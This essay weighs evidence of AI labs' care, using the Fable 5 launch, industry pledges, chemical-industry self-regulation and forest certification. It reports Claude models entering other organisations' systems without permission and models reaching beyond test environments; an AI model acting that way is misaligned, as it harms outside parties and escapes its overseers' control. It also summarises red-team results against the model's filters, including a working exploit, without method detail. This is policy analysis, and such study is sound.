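| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions within hours; several steps of an attack, some of the time, after about two more days |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | A working Firefox exploit, after five days spent adapting an earlier method |

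The launch announcement reported no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing. The system card shows that the public bounty, which accounts for roughly that many hours, tested the filters on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that participants could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after the filter blocked them. Real attackers might be able to do both.

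In the same document, Anthropic said it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A standard this definite would have been useful in April. The British institute's interim findings, from a short test that was still running at launch, do not clearly show whether the filters met it.

Anthropic published the institute's partial success and the Trajectory Labs exploit alongside the better results. A careless lab would have been less likely to do that, although even a careless lab would have known that a government institute could report its own findings.

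#### What the filters cost

According to Anthropic's launch figures, the filters divert fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes both correct and mistaken diversions, and the rate differs greatly between customers. A novelist might never trigger the filters, while a biologist would trigger them constantly, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic says the cyberattack filter will also block penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their systems, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to "known good actors".

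These customers have money to spend, but how much broad filters cost Anthropic depends on what it would otherwise have done. Suppose the model would earn $100 million a month with narrow filters and $95 million with broad ones, and that building precise filters would take two more months. Launching immediately with broad filters would earn $190 million over those two months, which the company would lose by waiting. A careless lab that could not get away with weak filters would also launch with broad ones.

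Anthropic's own account fits this reasoning. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point from the users' side, writing that without the filters users would have had Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time.

The filters are evidence of care only compared with an immediate launch with weaker filters. In the example, the difference in cost is $5 million a month, which a careless lab would pay if the reputation it gained were worth more than that. Withholding the model would cost a careful or careless lab twenty times as much.

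Anthropic's later changes are more informative, because complaints from paying users gave it a reason to relax the filters everywhere. In August it cut the number of biology requests they diverted by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and education questions. It kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, so drug developers still could not use Fable 5 for their work. Anthropic chose a wider margin of caution for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at cyberattacks, though the company reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

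Another rule may have put off some business customers. Anthropic required everything users sent to or received from models of this class to be stored for 30 days, so it could investigate attacks. It promised not to train models on the data, but a company that doesn't let its suppliers keep any data could not have accepted the original terms.

Other safeguards cost Anthropic nothing and may have helped it commercially. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 give weaker help with building advanced AI models, without telling users. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be worse. After researchers reacted angrily, it switched within 48 hours to openly diverting these requests to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's reason legitimate but thought competition might also explain the limit. *Behold Mythos!* objected that customers should be free to build competing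 products. Since a careless lab would also be happy to hinder its competitors, outsiders should give this limit little or no weight as a sign of care.

#### Why June?

The timing does not fit the theory that Anthropic was waiting for a rival, because on 2 June it estimated that it would be 6 to 12 months before many other companies had models of this class. But a model earns the most while it has no equal, so a careless lab would also have wanted to release early. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed paperwork to sell shares to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. The commercial and safety explanations may both be true.

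For reasons unrelated to safety, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay for their use until the company had enough computing capacity. This limit supports the view that Anthropic was short of chips. It also shows that a company with a shortage can still sell a model publicly by charging for each token, so a shortage alone need not have kept Mythos Preview off the market. The comparison isn't exact, because Fable 5's much lower price suggests that it may be cheaper to run.

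### The suspension from 12 June to 1 July

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not immediately and reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

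The law would have required a careless lab to obey the order too, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and those 19 days are not evidence that Anthropic voluntarily held back.

The suspension provides some evidence about the filters. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and that its filters had been blocking such routine work only as an extra precaution. It also reported that government researchers who tested the filters agreed they were very strong. The reply is plausible, but Anthropic gave it while trying to get its main product back on sale.

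Anthropic then trained another filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but mistakenly flagged a larger number of ordinary programming requests. The extra false alarms hurt the company somewhat, but a careless lab would have accepted them too to get the controls lifted.

The suspension also shows how little a company commits itself to when it releases a model through its own servers. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in a day, but OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had downloaded the weights, so OpenAI had a better reason to move slowly.

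### Who gets trusted access

Trusted access means giving a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users. Anthropic expanded its programme on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and it required each partner to meet its security standards before getting the model. These criteria are based on risk, but Anthropic applied them itself.

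Vetted users also benefited from the June price cut, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at about a third of Mythos Preview's price. The vetting stayed in place throughout. A lab that judged users' trustworthiness by their ability to pay would have had no reason to cut prices this way unless competitors had forced it to.

At the June launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for a wider programme. By December, Anthropic had one programme for security teams and another for life scientists, and organisations could apply to either. Open applications make favouritism easier to detect, because a qualified organisation that Anthropic rejects can complain publicly, but the company still decides who qualifies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board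 should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after publishing unflattering results.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios reported that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. TechSpot reported that the company had also set up a working group much like Anthropic's. Since both companies run such programmes, having one does little to show which company is more careful.

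The filters on their public models offer a better comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step attacks. The institute had not found one for Fable 5 by the time that model launched. But it warned that its Fable 5 results came from a short test and were not directly comparable with its tests of other models. GPT-5.5 was also less capable at hacking than Fable 5, so bypassing its filters gave an attacker less. A fair comparison would require the institute to attack both companies' filters for the same number of hours and publish both results.

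## Judging industry-wide pledges by the chemical industry's record

Twenty AI companies have signed the commitments that began in Seoul, and smaller groups signed pledges at the White House in 2023 and 2026. Every signatory to a pledge makes the same promise, so the wording cannot help outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one. They have to look at which companies chose to sign and whether signing changed what those companies did.

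The AI pledges are recent, and outsiders see little of what happens inside the companies. The American chemical industry has a longer record. Its main trade association adopted a safety and pollution pledge in 1989, and the federal government has collected data on individual plants' toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers could compare the emissions of members and non-members before and after the pledge.

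### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident hurt the whole industry, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, to take part. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's ten guiding principles and six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices covering matters such as accident prevention, pollution and relations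 with people living near a plant.

The codes required each company to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but let it choose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. A company could comply by phasing out a solvent or, as King and Lenox note, by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, with no outside check required, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone by the time of King and Lenox's study. One member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

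### Who joins, and what they do afterwards

Economists who doubt that such schemes work point to adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that poor performers join a scheme because membership hides their record. Suppose 40 of 100 chemical companies are clean and 60 are dirty. Joining is easy because nobody checks, and half of the clean companies join. Dirty companies gain more from the cover because they have more to fear from lawsuits and protests, so 80% of them join. The scheme now has 20 clean members and 48 dirty ones. Only 29% of members are clean, compared with 40% of the industry, so an outsider should trust a member less than a company picked at random.

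Moral hazard means that companies make less effort once they have joined a pledge, because nobody can see or punish the difference. Suppose a company expects to lose $12 million to protests and lawsuits unless it spends $10 million on equipment that cleans its exhaust gases, so it buys the equipment. If membership reassures critics enough to cut the expected loss to $4 million, the equipment is no longer worth buying, and the chief executive can still sign a report of continued progress without it.

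Other scholars expected Responsible Care to work without penalties. Chief executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, and the association held thousands of meetings a year where leading companies could press the laggards to improve. Members could also copy each other's best methods. Peer pressure and copying should both have helped the worst performers most.

King and Lenox tested these ideas on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. Companies were more likely to be members in 1990 if their emissions were higher than expected, or if they were larger or better known.

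This fits adverse selection, but the link was weak, with a correlation of only 0.08 between membership and relative emissions. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more fully. Most of the 130 companies in the programme in 1990 had presumably belonged to the trade association before the programme existed and would have had to resign to stay out, so their membership is poor evidence that they wanted to hide something. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They too tended to be dirtier than companies that stayed out, although King and Lenox did not see dirty companies rushing to join.

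### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox found that members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996. They then used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time to remove constant differences between companies. Membership was still associated with slower improvement, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that membership did no harm, because the method relies on companies that joined or left during those years, and few did.

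King and Lenox also compared the years before 1990 with the years after. Non-members cut their total emissions by about 11 percentage points a year more after 1990 than before, while members cut theirs by only about 2 points more. The gap remained significant with fixed effects. They suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more by drawing critics' attention to them. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully report great progress.

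A more elaborate method is to find something that pushes a company to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate this with Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Pressure from regulators at a Dow plant in New Jersey makes it cheaper for the company to join Responsible Care, because it has to clean up there anyway. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nobody pressured that plant. Researchers can then compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants owned by non-members.

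Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution among members in an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution, adjusted for plant size, was 7 to 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. Their published 2013 paper covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant in that sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of reductions.

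The two versions use somewhat different measures, but the change in the estimate shows how much it depends on the sample and method. The method could also bias the estimate in either direction. A company under pressure in New Jersey might move dirty production to Louisiana, which would make membership look worse than it was, or use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, which would make membership look better. The finding that members did not cut pollution more than similar non-members is therefore more secure than any estimate of how much more they polluted.

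The raw figures give the opposite impression. Between 1990 and 2000, members' plants cut this measure of air pollution by 11.8% a year and other plants by 2.6%. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster whether or not they belong to an association. An association that published only the raw figures would look very successful.

### Accidents and outside certification

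The same two researchers found the opposite result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They again accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join, this time by using regulators' pressure over pollution, which should affect whether a company joins but not how many accidents it has. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%.

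Matching, which compares members' plants with others that were about as likely to belong to a member, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the earlier estimate. It can't allow for unmeasured differences, such as managers who care more about safety. Even the smaller reduction implies savings of $180 million a year.

For accidents that involved production processes or breaches of the codes, the estimated fall was 5.75 per 100 plants. Oddly, that is larger than the estimated fall for accidents of all kinds, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

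From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a company meets a standard. If Responsible Care had failed on pollution only because nobody checked, emissions should have fallen after that. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

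Certification may have had an effect too small for these results to detect. It may have had little effect on pollution because an honest auditor can certify that a company follows a code while its emissions stay the same, if the code does not set a level for them. It may have had little effect on accidents because members had already made the easier improvements before 2005. Forestry labels offer a better test of outside auditors because they differ in who writes the standard and who checks it.

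### Whether members kept only the promises that paid

Perhaps members kept the promises that served their own interests and neglected the rest. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm neighbours, who may never learn where their illness came from.

Stock market evidence supports the claim about accidents. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The company responsible lost an average of about 1% of its market value in the five days after an accident, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. Shareholders therefore had a reason to want fewer accidents even if they cared only about the value of their shares.

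But if preventing accidents pays, non-members should have done it too, so self-interest alone does not explain why membership would make a difference. Know-how may explain it. The association ran workshops and improved an emergency centre that connected people at the scene of an accident with experts on the chemicals involved, and large members helped small ones. Advice changes what a company does only if the company already wants the result. King and Lenox made the same point before anyone had published the accident figures, arguing that members' best methods should spread most easily when they also benefit the company that adopts them.

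Another possible explanation for the pattern is that members worked on whatever the public noticed, since accidents make the news and routine emissions rarely do. If so, publishing better information about emissions might improve members' behaviour, whereas a fine or a tax would be needed if they were acting purely out of self-interest.

The self-interest explanation is plausible but has been tested only loosely, because it accounts for two outcomes that researchers already knew. Some emissions cuts also save money by wasting less raw material. A sharper test would check whether members cut emissions of expensive chemicals more than emissions of equally toxic cheap ones.

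### Investors and inspectors rewarded the programme anyway

Responsible Care still changed how outsiders treated the industry. Barnett and King measured how other chemical companies' share prices moved when one company had an accident. The table gives their estimates of how an average accident affected the share price of a company with operations in the same line of business.

| Period | Loss of share value at other companies |
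|---|---|
| 1980 to 1984, before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989, after Bhopal | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, after Responsible Care | Negligible |

The improvement might simply have come from the memory of Bhopal fading. Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their model and found no significant effect, but their measures of time overlap enough to make the test weak. Their model also explains only 1 to 2% of the movement in share prices, which is normal for studies of this kind.

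Barnett and King found that members' shares held up no better than non-members' when another company had an accident, so investors do not seem to have treated membership as a sign of quality. But after 1989, an accident at a member did less damage to other companies' shares, members or not, than it would have done before. Barnett and King suggest that members' plant tours and quick public explanations reassured people. Investors may also have judged that a better organised industry was less likely to face strict new laws. In either case, a careless member's accidents did the industry less harm because it belonged to the programme.

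This is what signalling theory predicts for a scheme with no barrier to entry. Barnett and King list what membership needs in order to work as a signal:

- Rules that make joining too expensive for poor performers.
- Rewards large enough that good performers want to join.
- A credible check, usually by an outside auditor.
- A way for outsiders to reward or punish individual companies.

Before 2005, Responsible Care lacked at least the first and the third.

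Government inspectors also seem to have given members credit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspects some workplaces after accidents or complaints and others according to a plan. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reports that members of Responsible Care had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. The difference was too small to lower a member's overall chance of an inspection.

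Sending inspectors elsewhere may have been sensible if members really had fewer accidents. But a plant's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so careless members could benefit too. In the terms of the earlier worked examples, membership had a real value, B, which every member received whatever it did about safety.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge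 to government action".

Like the chemical codes, the AI promises had no inspector. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The July text also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a company behind the leaders could release a model that the promises didn't cover. In September the government changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

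*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the sixteen companies had kept their word. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of them scored every answer separately, agreed on about 76% of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

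The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. One of the paper's tables shows 23% instead because it lists Palantir with full marks, although the text includes it among the companies that scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company got a point if Wang and colleagues found a company document showing that it had done what it promised. A company that had done the work but published nothing about it got no point, the same as a company that had done nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be fulfilling the others privately.

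Suppose 85% of the companies guard their weights well and one in five of those describes its precautions publicly. The average score would be 17%. It would also be 17% if only 17% of the companies guarded their weights well and all of those described their precautions publicly. An outsider can't tell from the score which situation is real.

The chemical industry's record suggests that the first case is closer to the truth for companies that build valuable models, because a thief who copied the weights would have the company's main product. These companies also have good reason to say little about their security. Some of the sixteen mostly do not build models, so they may have scored zero because they had nothing to protect.

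The scores can also be too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks. Meta's partnerships with child protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

The results on individual questions fit the idea that companies keep profitable promises, or at least publicise them. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies also use this information to sell their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share private information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. But disclosure is easiest when it also serves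 as advertising, so the pattern could come from what companies publish rather than what they do.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. This gap does not show that committing early made companies more careful, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. They think it more likely that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Most of the first seven were also large companies or leading labs, which publish a great deal about their models anyway. The chemical industry's raw figures similarly overstated how well members had done, until researchers adjusted for each plant's starting point.

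Much of what researchers know about Responsible Care comes from emissions reports that US law required from both members and non-members. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public record of how well companies protect model weights or how many dangerous faults their own tests find.

### The White House accord of September 2026

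On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, because President Trump prefers that name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no new legal requirements.

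The circumstances resembled those that produced Responsible Care, though nobody had died. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Every large AI company had reason to fear that the public and Congress would blame the whole industry.

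Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
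3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This goes further than the chemical codes of 1989 because it includes an outside auditor from the start. But like those codes, it sets requirements for inputs rather than results. A company must correct the problems it identifies, but none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which the company must delay or withhold a model.

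Outsiders can learn almost nothing about a company from its signature alone. A careless lab would have had every reason to accept a White House invitation to sign, since signing had no immediate downside and no court will enforce the document. Refusing would have meant offending a president who can influence government contracts and export rules. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but are not among the six, and outsiders can learn little from their absence without knowing whether the White House asked them.

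The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on dates, which are listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By then the White House was naming SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as the sixth member instead of xAI. The commitments remain voluntary.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | How a careless lab could comply |
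|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Give the auditor a narrow task and little access |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Choose distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write standards that it already meets |
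| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | Schedule a meeting, then postpone it |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later.

The December deadlines are useful mainly because missing them suggests that a lab is careless. Suppose 95% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones would meet them. An outsider who thought a lab was 40% likely to be careful should raise that only to 44% if it meets the deadlines, but lower it to 14% if it misses them.

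Outsiders will learn more from what companies do beyond the minimum. A company could name its auditor, publish the contract's scope and let the auditor report its findings publicly. This would be harder for a careless lab than a careful one, because the careless lab's auditor would probably have more problems to report.

If AI companies behave as chemical companies seem to have done, the accord may work best against the incidents that prompted it. A company whose model breaks into a hospital's computers is embarrassed and may be sued, so each company has its own reasons to prevent such break-ins, and regular meetings under the accord could spread the best ways to do so. The accord seems less likely to bring progress on dangers that would mostly harm other people, or on precautions that would let a rival get ahead. This prediction rests on one industry, and the accident results behind it vary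 a great deal with the method of analysis.

The US nuclear power industry is a more hopeful precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

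The six AI companies are few enough to watch one another, as the nuclear companies did. But regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, whereas AI companies are racing each other, and no federal agency has the power to shut down a model for breaking the accord. According to the accord, its measures might eventually become law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said that companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Congress and the White House share Sacks's view, the companies have little reason to fear that falling short will lead to a law.

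## Judging who writes and checks the standard, with evidence from forestry

Since 2005, outside auditors have checked American chemical companies against a code the industry wrote for itself, with no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. That record cannot show whether a code written by outsiders would have worked better, but forestry offers some evidence. A timber company in the United States can choose between a label that environmental groups helped to found and one that its own trade association founded, and researchers have studied both the rules and the forests.

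### Two labels for the same timber

In 1992 governments at the Earth Summit in Rio failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. A year later environmental groups, social activists and some businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which labels timber from forests that meet its rules. The American Forest and Paper Association, the industry's trade association, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 as a code of conduct for its members. According to *Comparing Forest Certification Standards in the U.S., Part I*, the SFI later came under the control of an independent board and added outside certification and a product label.

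The FSC has ten international principles, such as respect for the rights of indigenous peoples, and dozens of more detailed criteria. It leaves inspections to accredited certifying organisations, which audit a forest before it gets a certificate and then inspect it every year of the certificate's five-year term (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015, *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*). A forest can lose its certificate if its managers do not correct faults promptly. The SFI also relies on accredited outside auditors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes the two programmes as very similar in many regards.

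The company seeking certification normally pays for the audit. Rana and Sills (2017), in *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests*, explain that companies are supposed to recover this cost through higher prices or easier access to buyers, but that these gains have been hard to obtain. An auditor who depends on such clients has some reason to be lenient under either label, so the clearest difference between the two labels is who wrote the rules.

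### Why counting requirements misleads

*Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2020) compares how the rules of the two American programmes changed over time. Scholars had disagreed about whether competition between labels raises or lowers standards, partly because they meant different things by a strict standard. The paper separates a standard's scope (the issues it covers), its prescriptiveness (how far it dictates what a company must do) and its performance levels (how good the results have to be).

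Both programmes became more prescriptive, the FSC more than the SFI. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them. This fits the idea that industry-backed schemes tend to become stricter in ways that cost companies little. The study compared only written rules, so it doesn't show how companies managed their forests.

Suppose an industry label and an activist label each add ten requirements. Eight of the industry label's additions pay for themselves, such as training that reduces waste, and the other two cost $1 a hectare each. Only two of the activist label's additions pay for themselves, and the other eight cost $1 a hectare each. The labels look equally strict by number of requirements, but an ordinary company pays $2 a hectare to meet the industry label's and $8 to meet the activist label's. If either label brings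 in $5 a hectare in extra sales, the company will adopt the industry label and refuse the activist one.

A company that already protects its streams and rare species meets five of the eight costly requirements, so the activist label would cost it only $3 a hectare, and it would join. The label is a good signal because only companies that were already careful hold it. But it changes forestry practice very little, because those companies had done most of the work beforehand and the companies that most needed to change stayed out.

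### Telling good forests from improved forests

The same sorting makes it hard to measure what a label achieves. Suppose that 50 remote forests lose 1 hectare of trees a year each and that 50 forests near cities lose 10. Twenty of the remote forests and five of those near cities get certificates, which have no effect on tree loss. The certified forests then lose an average of 2.8 hectares a year and the others 6.4. The certifier could truthfully advertise that certified forests lose less than half as many trees as the others, even though certification saved no trees.

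Something similar happened in Mexico. Certified forests there tended to be larger than others and, in some regions, farther from cities, and the FSC's first promoters concentrated on forests that already had good managers. Blackman and colleagues used satellite data on tree loss from 2001 to 2012 to compare 64 forests that had held certificates with 2,946 that never had. Like the researchers who studied chemical plants, they compared each forest with itself over time and with similar uncertified forests. They also analyzed those 64 forests separately.

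None of these comparisons detected an effect on deforestation. Most estimates showed slightly more clearing in certified forests, though the differences could easily be due to chance. The average forest lost only about 0.11% of its area a year, so small effects are hard to detect. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, certification might have cut clearing by about a quarter without the study detecting it.

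Blackman and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. One is that auditors in Mexico mostly asked for minor changes. An earlier study of more than 1,000 correction requests to 35 Mexican forests found that the requests dealt largely with procedures and with social, economic and legal matters. The other is that certification may have reduced damage to standing forest, such as careless felling, which the satellite data did not record. Audits elsewhere seem to have demanded more, since a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most requests required real changes on the ground.

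In the Mexican data, estimated clearing in certified forests rose in the fourth year after certification and fell sharply in the fifth, the year before the auditors decided whether to renew. The pattern was not statistically significant, but Blackman and colleagues see it as a hint that managers cleared land before the audit that mattered most.

### Results from other countries

Results elsewhere are less uniform. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared villages in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and air pollution by 31%, but increased perforation (holes in otherwise unbroken forest) by an average of 4 square kilometres.

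Rana and Sills studied ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia. To estimate what would have happened without certification, they compared each forest with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of uncertified forests whose past tree loss resembled its own. Certification seemed to reduce deforestation in most years, but the effect was rarely distinguishable from zero. In Brazil, it consistently reduced the loss of small patches of trees, which were probably cut by loggers, but had no consistent effect on large clearings, which were more likely made by outsiders for farmland. A plausible reason is that an audit can change how a company fells trees more easily than it can stop a neighbour from clearing land.

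The largest effect comes from central Africa. *Do Forest-Management Plans and FSC certification reduce deforestation in the Congo Basin?* matched 25 certified logging concessions with similar ones that had no approved management plan. Between 2000 and 2010, those without a plan lost an average of 1,107 hectares of forest each. The certified concessions lost an average of 514 hectares less, a difference of nearly half.

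Certification probably explains only part of the reduction in forest loss. All 25 certified concessions already had a management plan, which the law in those countries requires, and more than half had one before 2005. Concessions with plans from before 2006 lost 74% less forest than similar ones without plans, while later plans had no detectable effect by 2010. If slightly more than half of the certified concessions had these early plans, the plans alone could explain a reduction of about 40%. The first FSC certificates in the region date from 2005, so no concession was certified for about the first half of the decade.

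None of these studies compares an activist-backed standard with an industry-backed one. The closest evidence comes from Chile, where *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) examined three voluntary schemes. The industry largely developed a certificate called CERTFOR, environmental groups instigated a moratorium on clearing natural forest, and the two sides cooperated considerably on the FSC (Stanford News, *Stanford researchers find effective recipe for slowing deforestation*). All three relied on the threat of losing customers. Together they saved nearly 4,000 hectares of natural forest, which Mongabay's *Market-based conservation programs slow deforestation in Chile, study finds* (2016) calls a marginal success for schemes that had aimed to stop deforestation completely. The FSC was the most effective.

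The comparison in Chile is imperfect because large companies that had started with CERTFOR later adopted the FSC as well, under pressure from foreign buyers. The FSC's results may therefore partly reflect improvements that began under CERTFOR. A Swedish study that Blackman and colleagues cite found that neither the FSC nor a rival certificate reduced breaches of the rules for Sweden's most valuable forests.

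There is fairly good evidence that who writes a standard affects how much it demands, but weaker evidence that a more demanding standard protects more forest. A label that identifies good companies without changing how they behave can still help a customer avoid the worst ones. But a government that wants to save forests needs companies to change, and so does a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary AI safety schemes.

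### Who writes an AI lab's standard

Each AI company writes its own safety framework, so a timber company that designs its own label is a closer comparison than the SFI, which began as a common code for many companies and later came under an independent board. California prescribes which topics a framework must cover, but this is like counting a standard's requirements. A company can add definitions, reporting lines and a review committee without adding anything that would delay a release.

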